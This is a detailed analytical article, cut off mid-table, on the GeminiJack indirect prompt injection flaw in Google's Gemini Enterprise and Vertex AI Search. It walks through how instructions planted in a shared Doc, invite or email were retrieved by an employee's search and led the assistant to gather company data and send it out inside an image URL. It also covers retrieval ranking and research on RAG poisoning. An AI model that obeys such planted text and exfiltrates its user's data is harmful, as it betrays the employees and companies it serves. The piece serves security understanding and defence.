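# GeminiJack: zero-click data theft from Gemini Enterprise search through a shared document, invite or email

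## What Gemini Enterprise search does and what Noma Security disclosed

GeminiJack is the name of both an attack and the security flaw it used in two Google products: Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's assistant and search product for company data, and Vertex AI Search, its product for building search applications. Noma Security, which sells security software for AI systems, found the flaw in the first half of 2025, named it and published it on 8 December 2025. An outsider could exploit it by getting a single document, calendar invitation or email to an employee, with instructions for the assistant in its text. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant could follow those instructions, collect other company data and send it out inside the web address of an image. Google says it has mitigated the flaw.

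### One product under several names

Gemini Enterprise gives employees a chat box for asking about whatever their company has on file. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (Kurian, 2025), the launch post by the head of Google Cloud, lists sources it can draw on, including Google Workspace (the suite that includes Gmail, Calendar and Docs), Microsoft 365, and business applications such as Salesforce and SAP. An administrator decides which sources to connect, and each connected source is a data store. An employee can then ask one question and get one written answer drawn from mail, files and calendar entries, instead of searching each application in turn.

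Google also offers a separate Gemini assistant in a side panel in Gmail and Docs. In *Q4 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai, gave investors sales figures for Gemini Enterprise and mentioned Gemini in Workspace separately. Noma reported GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, not in the side panel, but some journalists confused the products. Ticong (2025) named the wrong product in the headline *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, and Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, described Gemini Enterprise as AI features built into Gmail, Calendar and Docs. The mistake is understandable, since Noma's attack targeted Workspace data. The security company HiddenLayer found that instructions hidden in documents or emails could make the Workspace assistant pass phishing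 links to its users, a separate weakness that SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* mentions for comparison.

Gemini Enterprise was called Agentspace until 9 October 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*. The notes date general availability, when Google opened the finished product to all customers, to 31 July 2025. A note of 8 May 2025 already describes what each type of Agentspace licence allowed, so some customers had the product before general availability. Noma also found the flaw before then, when the product was still called Agentspace, but its December report used the later name.

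Vertex AI Search is a developer tool that lets a company add search to its website or an internal application without building the search engine itself. It also seems to have done the searching inside Agentspace. In a note of 2 July 2025 about exact-phrase search, Google Cloud named Vertex AI Search as the system that looks for the words, and SC Media calls it a built-in feature of the assistant. That would explain why the same flaw appeared in two products, though this is an inference from the documentation.

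Google has changed the names again since then. It made Vertex AI part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It now sells Vertex AI Search as Agent Search, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. On a Google page from 2026, "Gemini Enterprise" may therefore refer to the employees' assistant or to the developers' platform.

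### The attack in four steps

Both products used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. In Gemini Enterprise, the model's context window, which is all the text it reads before answering, contains its standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages. Anyone who can get text into the context window has some chance of steering the answer. An outsider without access to the chat box can do this by placing instructions in content that the model will later read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

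The technique was familiar by 2025. SC Media compares GeminiJack with EchoLeak, a flaw Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, security companies regularly demonstrate such attacks on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

Noma's example was a search for budgets. Going by the passages of its report that Paganini and SecurityWeek quote, the attack ran like this:

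1. Planting. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking Google Doc about budgets and shares it with someone at the company, without a notification. A calendar invitation or an email would serve as well. The text of this planted item includes instructions to search the company's data for sensitive terms, such as "acquisition", and to load the results into the address of an image on a server that the attacker controls.
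2. An employee's search. Some time later an employee asks Gemini Enterprise to show the company's budgets. The planted item is about budgets too, so the search engine retrieves it and adds it to the context window.
3. The model acts on the planted text. It handles the attacker's instructions as if they were part of the request, and searches the connected Gmail, Calendar and Docs data for the attacker's terms.
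4. The image request. The answer contains an image tag that points to the attacker's server, with the collected data written into the address. The employee's browser tries to load the image, as browsers do, and in asking for it sends the data to the attacker.

This last step worked because Google did not filter such tags out of the assistant's answers. The employee still got the budget information, so the search would have looked successful.

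Noma called the attack "zero-click". The victim never has to open the planted item, click on anything in it or know that it exists, but does have to run a search. SecurityWeek goes too far in reporting that the method needed no user interaction; TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* correctly reports that it needed none "beyond a normal search". The attacker therefore cannot choose when the theft happens, and gets nothing from a planted item that no search retrieves. This is little reassurance to a company, because its employees use the product to search.

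### The disclosure and its dates

Noma reports that it discovered the flaw on "05/06/25" and told Google the same day. That date is 6 May in the American order and 5 June in the order most other countries use. TechNadu gives 6 May and SecurityWeek gives May, while SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* give June. TechNadu and SC Media disagree even though both quote Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead. Noma published 216 days after it told Google if the date is 6 May, or 186 days after if it is 5 June.

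Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google confirmed receipt of the report in August and then started working on it with Noma. If that is right, Google took between two and four months to acknowledge the report. SC Media says the two companies resolved the problem by November, which is consistent with SecurityWeek's December report that comprehensive mitigations had gone out "in recent weeks". The work included separating Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise.

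According to its own release dates, Google opened the product to all customers on 31 July, after Noma had sent in its report and, by Infosecurity Magazine's account, before Google had confirmed receiving it. Google relaunched the product under its new name on 9 October, probably also before the fix was complete. It may have added some protection before November, but none of these outlets gives dates for the individual changes.

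### How well the evidence supports the claims

The technical account comes from Noma and consists of a written report with a step-by-step proof of concept and a video. According to SC Media, the video shows the researchers extracting information from a Gemini Enterprise environment after a search. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description of its findings was accurate and that the vulnerability had been mitigated. This makes the account more credible than Noma's word alone, because Google had good reason to dispute a flaw that did not exist or that worked differently.

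Google has published little about GeminiJack in its documentation. Its release notes for Gemini Enterprise have no entry on GeminiJack from January 2025 to February 2026, although an entry of 6 February 2026 announces a fix for an unrelated vulnerability, with its identifying number and possible impact. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) refers to a company advisory on the fix, dated 9 December, but does not quote it or give its title. This may be Noma's own report, published the day before.

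Noma has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a platform for monitoring and controlling companies' AI systems, has raised $132 million from investors, and builds its researchers' findings directly into that platform, as Levi explained in an interview for CTech's *Noma*. Google confirmed the attack, so this interest is no reason to doubt it, but it is a reason to read Noma's larger claims closely. Paganini relays one of them, that a single planted item could be used to steal years of email, a full calendar and entire document repositories. Levi told TechNadu that Noma had extracted lengthy emails but had not established the maximum amount, so the claim about repositories is an extrapolation.

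There is no known case of anyone using GeminiJack against a real company. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, may give some readers the opposite impression. The entry classes GeminiJack as an "AI incident", meaning that harm has happened, rather than a "hazard", meaning that harm was only plausible. But an AI system writes these labels, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. The entry also labels eleven individual news articles about GeminiJack, nine as incidents and two as hazards. The explanation for Infosecurity Magazine's article counts it as an incident because harm "has occurred or was possible", a description that also covers hazards. The explanation for Paganini's article says the attack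 took place, but the article describes a researchers' demonstration. The explanation for SC Media's article says the fix came before any harm, which SC Media did not report.

The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. Noma says the theft set off no security tools and looked like a normal search to the employee, so a company that lost data this way might well not have noticed. Google would be better able to look for traces, but SecurityWeek, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine do not report that it did. On the other hand, an attacker would have had to think of the method before Noma published it and target one of the companies then using the product, which was not yet generally available in the first half of 2025.

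The largest number in the coverage is Ticong's claim, given without a source, that "millions of users were affected". It could have come from Google's own figures. Pichai (2025) put Gemini Enterprise at 2 million subscribers across 700 companies in late October 2025, and with the following quarter's results he reported more than 8 million paid seats at over 2,800 companies. About two million people therefore subscribed to the product around the time Google was finishing the fix. These figures don't show how many were exposed, because that depended on whether their administrators had connected Gmail, Calendar or Docs. They also exclude applications that other companies had built on Vertex AI Search. A user would have been affected in the ordinary sense only if an attacker had also planted something and a search had retrieved it, and no one is known to have been affected in this way. Ticong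 also described Google as "scrambling to contain" the flaw on 11 December, when, by SC Media's dates, the work had been finished for at least a week and a half.

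## Why company-wide search widened the exposure

How much data an attacker could have taken from a company through GeminiJack depended on which data stores the company had connected and what each employee could read in them. An administrator usually connects each source only once. In mid-2025, the procedure in Google Cloud's *Connect to Gmail* was to pick Gmail from a list of sources, choose a region, name the data store and attach it to a search app, with no step for leaving out particular mailboxes. For Drive, the administrator could follow Google Cloud's *Create a first-party data store* to connect either the whole drive or only named shared drives and folders.

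From then on, any employee's search could draw on the connected sources. Noma's researchers, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, described this as "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries". This does not mean that every employee could read everything in those sources. By September 2025 the chat box had a menu showing employees which sources a search would use, and from 21 October they could deselect a single connection, according to Google Cloud's release notes. It is unclear whether deselecting Gmail would have kept planted instructions from triggering a search of it.

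### Compared with an assistant that reads one document

If an assistant can read only the document its user has open, an attacker who shares a planted document must wait for an employee to open it and ask the assistant about it. The context window then holds the employee's question and the attacker's own document, so there is almost nothing to steal. The planted text could still mislead the employee, for instance with a phishing link. The risk is greater if an outsider can edit or comment on a genuine company document, because the rest of that document is then in the context window too, but the loss is still limited to that one file.

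Company-wide search removes both limits. The search engine brings the planted item to the model without anyone opening it, and the model can then search for more. In SC Media's example, the attacker plants a request for emails from the sales department. Those emails don't have to be related to the employee's question or to the place where the attacker planted the request. An attacker could use a Calendar invitation to collect mail from Gmail. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told SC Media that the general problem is models treating untrusted content as instructions and acting on it "across all connected data".

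Each new data store can add to the exposure twice, as a place to plant instructions and as a place to steal from. Three connected sources give nine combinations, and six give 36. By this count, the exposure grows roughly with the square of the number of sources. That is slower than Noma suggested when it told Infosecurity Magazine that the damage from a single vulnerability "expands exponentially" as AI agents gain access to more data. The square is also an upper limit, because anyone can send an employee an email or a calendar invitation, but few outsiders can write to a company's finance database.

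The important difference between assistants is what they can search, not where they appear on the screen. An assistant that opens beside a single document but can also search the user's mailbox belongs in the same category as company-wide search.

### Copying data into an index or searching it at the source

A data store can use what Google calls ingestion or federation. With ingestion, Google copies the data into an index that a search engine can look through quickly. With federation, Google leaves the data where it is and sends each query to the source. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* (July 2025), ingestion can give better results but takes more storage and time, while federation needs no storage but may find less.

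Both designs put retrieved passages in front of the model, so either could have delivered a planted item. They differ in how soon an item becomes searchable and how long it remains searchable. A connector that ingests data adds new and changed items to its copy every three hours by default, but these incremental updates do not remove deleted items. If someone deleted a planted item at the source, the copy could stay searchable until the next full update, which an administrator could schedule as rarely as once a week. With federated search, deleting the original should be enough to remove it from search results.

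Gemini Enterprise searches Drive without copying the data into its own index, according to Google Cloud's 2026 instructions for connecting Drive. It sends the employee's query to the Drive API, the interface other programs use to access Drive, and combines the results with those from other sources. Press accounts of GeminiJack often refer to indexed Workspace data, which is imprecise for Drive at least.

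In early July 2025, around the time Noma found the flaw, *Create a first-party data store* described two ways to connect Drive. These were the standard connector and "advanced drive indexing", which Google offered only to selected customers as a private preview. Google explained that a Workspace super administrator had to set up the advanced version because it indexes Drive data, which implies that the standard connector did not. The page gave no indexing option for Gmail or Calendar. Gemini Enterprise therefore searched most customers' Drive files, and probably all customers' mail and calendars, where they were already stored.

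According to the same page, written summaries of Drive search results and follow-up questions required advanced indexing. GeminiJack needed a model that wrote an answer from what the search found, so Noma may have tested a company account with indexing turned on. But Google Cloud's *Deploy and query Google Agentspace* (2025), a training session from 16 May, taught participants to create a Drive data store and have the assistant find and summarize information, so the assistant may have been able to do this with the standard connector as well. It is not clear from the coverage which kind of connection Noma used, but it hardly matters for a planted email or invitation.

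Google didn't settle on federation for all its own sources at once. In November 2025, Google Cloud still told administrators to decide whether to federate or ingest data from Google sources, which include databases as well as Drive.

### What the permission checks do

Gemini Enterprise does not show every employee everything in a data store. It checks permissions, and for a source with access control the check has three parts:

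1. Identity. The employee signs in through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts. Google uses it to establish who is searching.
2. Permissions. Each document has an access control list (ACL), which records the people and groups who may read it. Google compares the employee's identity and group memberships with this list.
3. Filtering. The search engine leaves out the documents that the employee may not read and returns the rest.

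In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* gave an example in which one user belongs to a group that may read page 1 and another belongs to a group that may read page 2. Google copies both pages into the index, along with a record of who is in each group. The first user's searches can return page 1 but not page 2. Google says this filter applies to search results, and since the model writes its answer from those results, the filter should limit the answer too.

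Copied permissions can be out of date. Administrators could set Google's copy of users and groups to update anywhere from every 30 minutes to every seven days, so someone who left a project group could in principle keep finding its documents for up to a week.

An employee may also have a different user name in another company's application. On 12 May 2025, around the time of Noma's discovery, Google released a finished version of a feature that matches such names to the employer's staff accounts, so the check works across both.

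For Workspace sources, Google relies on the employee's own login. In mid-2025 it refused Gmail searches made with personal Gmail accounts or service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. The 2026 instructions for Drive keep both rules and also list an error for users from a different organization. An outsider therefore could not query the company's assistant directly and needed an employee to run the search.

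### Why the checks did not stop the attack

Every document involved in the attack could pass these checks because the employee had access to it. The attacker had shared the planted item with the employee or sent it to the employee's mailbox or calendar, and the employee was entitled to read the stolen emails and files.

The planted instructions probably had only the same access as the employee who triggered them. According to Google's documentation, a Gmail search had to use a person's credentials, and Infosecurity Magazine also describes the model as scanning "authorized" Workspace data. Noma's wording is less clear. In the passage that Paganini quotes, the AI runs the attacker's instructions across all the Workspace sources "it has permission to access", which could mean that the assistant had wider access than the employee.

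A permission check tests whether a reader may see a document. In GeminiJack, the employee was the reader for both the budget search and the search that the attacker had planted, and the check gave the right result each time. The breach came afterwards, when the employee's browser requested the image and sent the data to the attacker's server with no further ACL check.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks the program into using its own authority to do it for them. In the textbook case, a compiler, which is a program that translates code, has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the file.

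The two cases differ in whose authority the program uses. The compiler has a permission of its own that its users lack, so removing that permission solves the problem. Gemini Enterprise searched Workspace with the employee's authority, and removing that would also stop the employee from searching. The usual advice to give a program no more access than it needs is therefore only a partial answer to GeminiJack. A search assistant needs to read whatever its user might ask about, which for many employees is years of mail and thousands of files.

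### How many searches, and how much data

The likelihood that someone triggers GeminiJack depends on how many employees can retrieve the planted item, while the amount of data the attacker gains depends on what the employee who triggers it can read. Accounts of the attack tend to conflate the two. Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025) reports both in consecutive paragraphs. Levi repeated to the outlet the claim about entire document repositories, and compared the planted text to a mine that anyone searching across several documents is likely to trip.

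Only the mailbox owner's searches can retrieve a planted email. An attacker who wants to reach more people can invite a whole department to a meeting or share a document with a large group. Their searches can retrieve the document only if the company's search app includes files from outside the organization.

Some assumed numbers make the difference clear. Let *n* be the number of people who can see the planted item, and suppose that each of them has a 1% chance in any week of running a search that retrieves it. One person gets through one week without doing so with probability 0.99. Over four weeks there are 4*n* such person-weeks, so the chance that nobody retrieves the item is 0.99^(4*n*), and the chance that at least one person does is

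1 − 0.99^(4*n*).

| People who can see the item | Chance of at least one trigger in four weeks | Average number of people who trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 87% | 2 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 8 |

Among 200 people, at least one is almost certain to trigger the attack, but the attacker would on average get the data of only about eight.

The formula assumes that searches are independent, so that one person's search doesn't change the chance that a colleague will run a similar one, or that the same person will do so again next week. In practice, many people look for budgets in the weeks when budgets are due, and hardly anyone does in between. In the extreme case, where all 200 run a matching search in the same weeks or not at all, the chance of any trigger in four weeks falls back to 4%, but a trigger then exposes everyone at once. Actual behavior would fall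 somewhere between these cases, so 99.9% is too high for a company whose employees tend to search at the same times. The average stays at eight however closely their searches coincide.

The 1% is also made up, since none of the coverage gives a measured rate. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model retrieves the item but ignores the instructions. Even an unreliable attack is serious, though, if enough people can trigger it. If the model obeyed the instructions half the time, the chance of a theft in four weeks would drop from 4% to 2% with one person, but only to 98% with 200.

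An attacker may still do better by targeting one person instead of a large audience. A finance director might search for budgets far more often than the average employee, with, say, a 20% chance each week. One email to the director would then have a 59% chance of being triggered within four weeks. If triggered, it would expose a mailbox worth more than those of eight randomly chosen employees, and only one person could notice the email.

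Similarly, Noma's claim about years of email can only refer to the email of employees who trigger the planted item. Each employee's search should reach only that employee's mailbox, so taking all of a company's email would have required every employee to trigger the item. Any limit on how much a single answer could carry would have restricted the theft further.

### When employees can read more than they should

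The two quantities are linked through shared files. Suppose all 200 people can see the planted item, but only two of them can read a confidential file about an acquisition. The attacker gets the file only if one of those two triggers the item, and on the assumptions above the chance of that is about 8% in four weeks. If someone has carelessly shared the file with all 200, any of them can trigger the theft, and the chance rises to over 99.9%. Both figures assume that the attacker's search terms find the file and that the model follows the planted instructions. Oversharing does little harm while nobody thinks to look for the file, but an assistant that searches everything on request removes that protection.

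Owners set the permissions on Drive files, but administrators have to supply them for company data in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service for businesses, or BigQuery, its service for analyzing large tables. Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* tells administrators to attach a list of permitted readers to each document, in a prescribed format, and to mark the data store as access-controlled when they create it. The same rule applies in Agent Search, formerly Vertex AI Search, where Google Cloud's *Set up data source access control* adds that administrators cannot change the setting for an existing data store, so one who forgets it would have to create the data store again.

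In mid-2025, companies also had a reason to go without per-employee permissions, because automatic imports from these services didn't support them. *Create a first-party data store* described two ways to import data. A one-time import respected access controls, but someone had to refresh the data by hand. A periodic import, then in public preview, refreshed the data every one, three or five days but ignored any access controls in it. Google also let selected customers connect AlloyDB, one of its database products, for live queries. All users of the app could see the same data through this connection, and Google advised administrators to limit in advance which tables it could read.

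A user of Google's developer forum seems to have run into this problem. In the thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, the user describes giving a test account permission only to open the Gemini Enterprise app. The account could not view a sample table in BigQuery, but the app showed its full content. Someone replied that Gemini Enterprise reads BigQuery through its own service account, so an employee's lack of access makes no difference unless the table has a column listing who may read each entry. The first user said that adding such a column to every existing table and updating it by hand would be highly inconvenient.

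This is one undated report from an anonymous user, but it fits Google's instructions. The situation it describes is also closer to the compiler than the Workspace case is, because the assistant has an authority that its user lacks. An attacker whose instructions reached such a table could take data that the employee had no right to see. This last step is an inference, because Noma's published steps cover Workspace data and the coverage doesn't establish whether the planted instructions could also search BigQuery.

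Google itself has corrected at least one case of excessive access. On 23 September 2025, it changed who could find incidents from ServiceNow, which many companies use for IT support requests. In the release notes, Google called the old behavior "too permissive", said the change "drastically reduces the possibility of data leaks", and warned that the new rules may be too strict for some customers. In the 54 days between general availability and the change, some employees' searches could presumably return incidents they should not have been able to see. Google does not connect the change with GeminiJack.

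On 2 October 2026, Google released a preview mode that lets its assistant query company databases with each employee's own credentials, without copying the data. The mode covers a group of connectors to operational and analytical data. Where it applies, it should prevent what the forum user described. It would not have stopped GeminiJack in Gmail, where searches already ran on the employee's credentials.

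## How a planted item reached the model

To reach the model, a planted item had to get into a source that Gemini Enterprise searched and then rank high enough in the results for an employee's question. The attacker controlled the delivery, but the ranking also depended on what the employee asked and what else the company had stored.

### Delivery by document, invitation or email

The three delivery routes that SC Media lists differ in who can use them and whose searches can return the item.

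| Route | Who can send it | Whose search can return it | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The owner of the mailbox | Nothing, unless Gmail treats it as spam |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who knows the address | Each person invited | Nothing, or respond to it, depending on the calendar's settings |
| Google Doc | Anyone with a Google account, unless the company blocks files from outside | Each person with access, if the search covers files that outsiders own | Nothing |

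Email is the simplest of the three. Google Cloud's July 2025 instructions for connecting Gmail set no condition on who had sent a message, so a stranger's email was presumably as searchable as a colleague's. An attacker could also reach many mailboxes at once by writing to a mailing list, if the list accepted mail from outside. However, an employee may read the email in their inbox, find it odd and report it. According to Paganini, the attacker's instructions could be in the subject line, the part of an email people are most likely to see.

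An invitation works similarly, but depends more on the recipient's settings. Google Calendar can add every invitation on arrival, only those from known senders, or only those the recipient has responded to. With the last setting, an ignored invitation should never be added to the calendar, where the search could find it. But Google normally sends an email with the invitation, so the same text may still be searchable in Gmail.

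A Doc shared without a notification is the least conspicuous, because it appears among the other files shared with the employee. Both Paganini and TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* describe the instructions as hidden. The attack did not require anyone to open the item, so hiding the instructions would help only if someone did.

Employees may also have had to authorize the connection to Drive once, long before the attack. In Google's 2026 instructions for Drive, users authorize the connection and then search. If the same was true in 2025, an employee who had never authorized Drive could not have retrieved a planted Doc, even if the administrator had connected Drive.

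### Whether a search could return an outsider's Doc

Noma described the Doc route in the most detail, and most of the coverage leads with it. It is also the only route that Google's documentation gives a reason to doubt.

In February 2026, Google Cloud told administrators connecting Drive to make sure all documents were accessible. They could put the documents in a shared drive "owned by the domain", meaning the company's own Workspace account, or make someone in the domain the owner. A Doc that an attacker creates in a private account and shares with an employee meets neither condition.

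On 30 March 2026, Google released a preview of a setting named "Include cross-domain documents". According to the Google Cloud release notes, it lets a company "search and index documents outside your organization". An administrator can tick a box for it when creating an app (Google Cloud, *Create an app*) or turn it on later (Google Cloud, *Manage web app features*). The setting applies to the whole app, and neither page mentions a way to admit documents from only one trusted partner. By September 2026, Google Cloud's Drive instructions included both the ownership condition and a pointer to the new setting.

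If a company had to turn on a setting in 2026 to search outsiders' documents, those documents presumably did not appear in its results while the setting was off. It is unclear whether the same was true in the first half of 2025, when Noma ran its attack.

Google Cloud's documentation from early July 2025 doesn't make clear whether the search covered Drive files owned by outsiders. It gave no ownership condition for Drive documents and did not mention outsiders' files. It offered to connect the "entire drive", which confused at least one customer. In an undated thread on Google's developer forum, *Google Drive 'All' data store*, a user asked whose files the option covered. In the user's test, a second person searched for and found a file that the data store's creator could not open. According to one reply, this meant that the option covers all files created by anyone in the organization, which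 would exclude an attacker's Doc. Another reply suggested that it covers everything the person searching has permission to see, which would include an attacker's Doc shared with that person. The test fits both readings, because the file seems to have come from inside the company.

There are several ways to reconcile the documentation with Noma's account:

- The search never returned outsiders' Docs before March 2026. The attacker would then have needed a way to put text into a document that the company owned, for instance as a supplier with editing rights, as a guest in one of the company's shared drives, or through an employee's hacked account. Sasi Levi of Noma told TechFinitive that the instructions could be in a "shared or externally contributed document", and the second half of that phrase would cover such cases.
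- The search did return them in 2025, and Google stopped this before February 2026, perhaps while it was fixing GeminiJack. The dates fit, but Google has not linked the two, and it may simply have been late in documenting an old limit.
- The answer depended on the type of connection. With advanced drive indexing, an administrator gave Google's system domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act on behalf of any user in the company, with permission to read their Drive files. A system with that access could probably have read files that outsiders had shared with employees. Google did not specify whether it put them in the index.

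Noma's description is evidence that the route worked for outsiders. In the passage Paganini quotes, the attacker creates a Doc and shares it with "someone in your organization", and Google has confirmed Noma's account. But the coverage doesn't establish who owned the Doc in Noma's demonstration, and the researchers may have used two accounts in the same test company. Google and Noma haven't published enough to settle whether the route worked for outsiders.

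Whether the Doc had to belong to the company mainly affects the number of possible attackers. If it did, only people who already had some foothold there could use this route. The overall danger changes less, because the ownership condition is specific to Drive and anyone could still send an email or an invitation. A company that turns on the cross-domain setting today removes whatever protection the condition gives.

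### From a question to a few passages

Once the planted item is in a searchable source, the search engine has to choose it. In a typical RAG system this takes four steps:

1. Splitting. The system cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, because a language model can read only so much at once and a short passage is easier to match to a question.
2. Turning text into vectors. A separate model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The developers train this model to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system converts the question in the same way.
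3. Scoring. The system compares the question's vector with each passage's vector.
4. Selecting. It passes the *k* passages with the highest scores to the language model, where *k* is a small number that the developer chooses.

A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a question **q** and a passage **p** it is

cos(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖).

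The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the first number in **q** times the first in **p**, the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the two vectors' lengths multiplied together, and dividing by it stops a passage from scoring higher just because its numbers are large. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The vectors in this example are invented and have three numbers each, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose an employee asks to see the company's budgets, and the question's vector is (4, 1, 0). The employee can read five passages.

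| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance department's budget for the fourth quarter | (5, 1, 1) | 0.98 |
| Attacker's document about budgets | (3, 2, 0) | 0.94 |
| Email asking managers for their spending figures | (2, 1, 1) | 0.89 |
| Minutes of a meeting about hiring | (2, 3, 0) | 0.74 |
| Travel policy | (2, 0, 4) | 0.43 |

For the attacker's document, the dot product is 4×3 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 14. The lengths are √17 and √13, and 14 divided by their product is 0.94. If *k* is 3, the model receives the finance department's budget, the attacker's document and the email to managers.

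The attacker's document only had to rank in the top three, not above the real budget. Here it displaced the minutes about hiring, which the employee would hardly have missed. The real budget was still among the results, so the model could give a useful answer. The formula measures how close a passage is to the question, regardless of who wrote it, so a stranger's text about budgets can score as well as the finance department's.

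In this example, the attacker's document would not reach the model if the employee could read three or more genuine passages that scored above 0.94. A finance director with hundreds of budget files might therefore be less likely to retrieve it in any one search than someone with only a few, although the director would probably search for budgets more often. Files on other subjects would not displace it, however many there were, because they score too low.

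Splitting a long document can also hinder the attacker, because the passage that matches the question may not contain the instructions. The model would then receive harmless text. A short email or invitation is more likely to stay in one piece.

### What is known about Google's ranking

It is uncertain how much of this applied to GeminiJack. According to *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, the product creates vectors for ingested data but does not index federated sources. The cases closest to the textbook process are in the July 2025 documentation. Splitting files into passages, which Google Cloud calls chunking, was optional for files imported from Cloud Storage, and administrators could adjust it for Drive under advanced indexing.

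With the standard Drive connector, Drive's own search finds the files, and it seems to rely at least partly on matching words. In a list of reasons a file might not turn up, Google Cloud explains that Drive can search only the first megabyte of a file's text and formatting, so it misses keywords after that point. A megabyte of plain text is well over 100,000 words, so the limit would not have excluded a planted Doc of ordinary length. Word matching alone would be enough for one of Paganini's sample searches, "find all documents with Sales". A vector search for "budget" could also find a document about spending plans that never uses the word.

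Google Cloud warned that federated search might find less. This could have hindered an attacker if the search missed the planted item, or helped if it missed genuine documents that would have pushed the item out of the results.

From 14 July 2025, according to the Google Cloud release notes, the product selected which data to copy from a connected source based on the quality of the assistant's answers. An item could therefore be in a connected source but not in the index. On 31 July, Google also introduced personalization, which used details of an employee's role and preferences to make answers more relevant. If these details affect the ranking, two colleagues who can read the same files may get different passages for the same question.

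Developers have been able to get a relevance score for each search result since March 2025, but they cannot tell from the score how Google calculated it. In its instructions for these data stores, Google does not disclose which embedding model it uses, how many passages it gives the assistant, or how it weighs an email against a Drive file when it blends results from several sources. It also does not say whether items from outside the company rank lower than items from inside, which would matter a great deal here. In Noma's demonstration, a planted item got through the ranking at least once, but the coverage does not report how many attempts that took or how many other budget documents were in the test account.

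### Experiments with planted text

Wei Zou and colleagues measured retrieval of planted text under more controlled conditions in *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper whose method later studies followed. They took public collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, chose questions in advance and planted five false texts for each question to make a language model give a particular wrong answer. The model gave that answer about 90% of the time. In the harder version of the test, the attacker knew the exact question but could not see the collection or the inner workings of the search engine.

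Although the five planted texts were among millions, the search engine passed on only five passages per question, so they could fill every place and leave the model with no genuine passage to contradict them. In GeminiJack, a single planted item shared the context window with real company data. Noma's attacker had an easier task in one respect, because the attack did not depend on the model accepting the item's facts over those in the other passages.

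Baolei Zhang and colleagues later reduced the number of planted texts to one in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and reported higher success rates than earlier methods. Their attacker also wanted a wrong answer to a known question, so the study is better evidence of how few texts an attacker needs than of theft.

Hongyan Chang and colleagues studied an attack much closer to GeminiJack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, published in January 2026. They point out that earlier studies of indirect prompt injection often assumed that the model would see the planted text. In their tests, natural questions rarely retrieved ordinary planted instructions. Text that they had optimized for retrieval came up nearly every time, across 11 test collections and eight embedding models, some of them commercial. The attacker only needed to be able to send text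 to the embedding model and get vectors back. In one test, a user asked an assistant made up of several AI agents to summarize emails on a common topic. A single planted email led the assistant to send out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers, in more than 80% of attempts. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The result for ordinary planted text gives reason to doubt that just any email containing instructions would have worked against Gemini Enterprise. Noma's item was not quite ordinary, since the attacker wrote it to be about budgets, but the wording of an employee's search and the competing files could still have kept it out of the results. The result for optimized text is harder to apply to Gemini Enterprise. Chang's attacker could query the search engine's embedding model, while an attacker targeting Gemini Enterprise would have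 had to guess which model Google used. For the standard Drive connector, there may have been no vectors to optimize against.

The collections also differ. In *PoisonedRAG*, everyone searched the same texts from Wikipedia and the web. In Gemini Enterprise, permission checks limit each employee to a different and much smaller collection, which may contain dozens of near-identical drafts of one budget or none.

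## Why the model treated retrieved text as instructions

Once the budget search had retrieved the attacker's document, Gemini Enterprise passed it to the model along with the employee's question and the other results. A language model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article published on 8 December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the weakness to this design. A database handles commands and stored data differently, he writes, but in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

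### What the model had in front of it

Suppose the search returned the three passages from the earlier ranking example. The context window would then have held something like this, though the order is a guess:

| Text | Who wrote it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions on how to answer | Google | To direct the model |
| The request to see the company's budgets | The employee | To direct the model |
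| Budget for the fourth quarter | The finance department | To inform |
| General text about budgets in the planted document | The attacker | To get the document retrieved |
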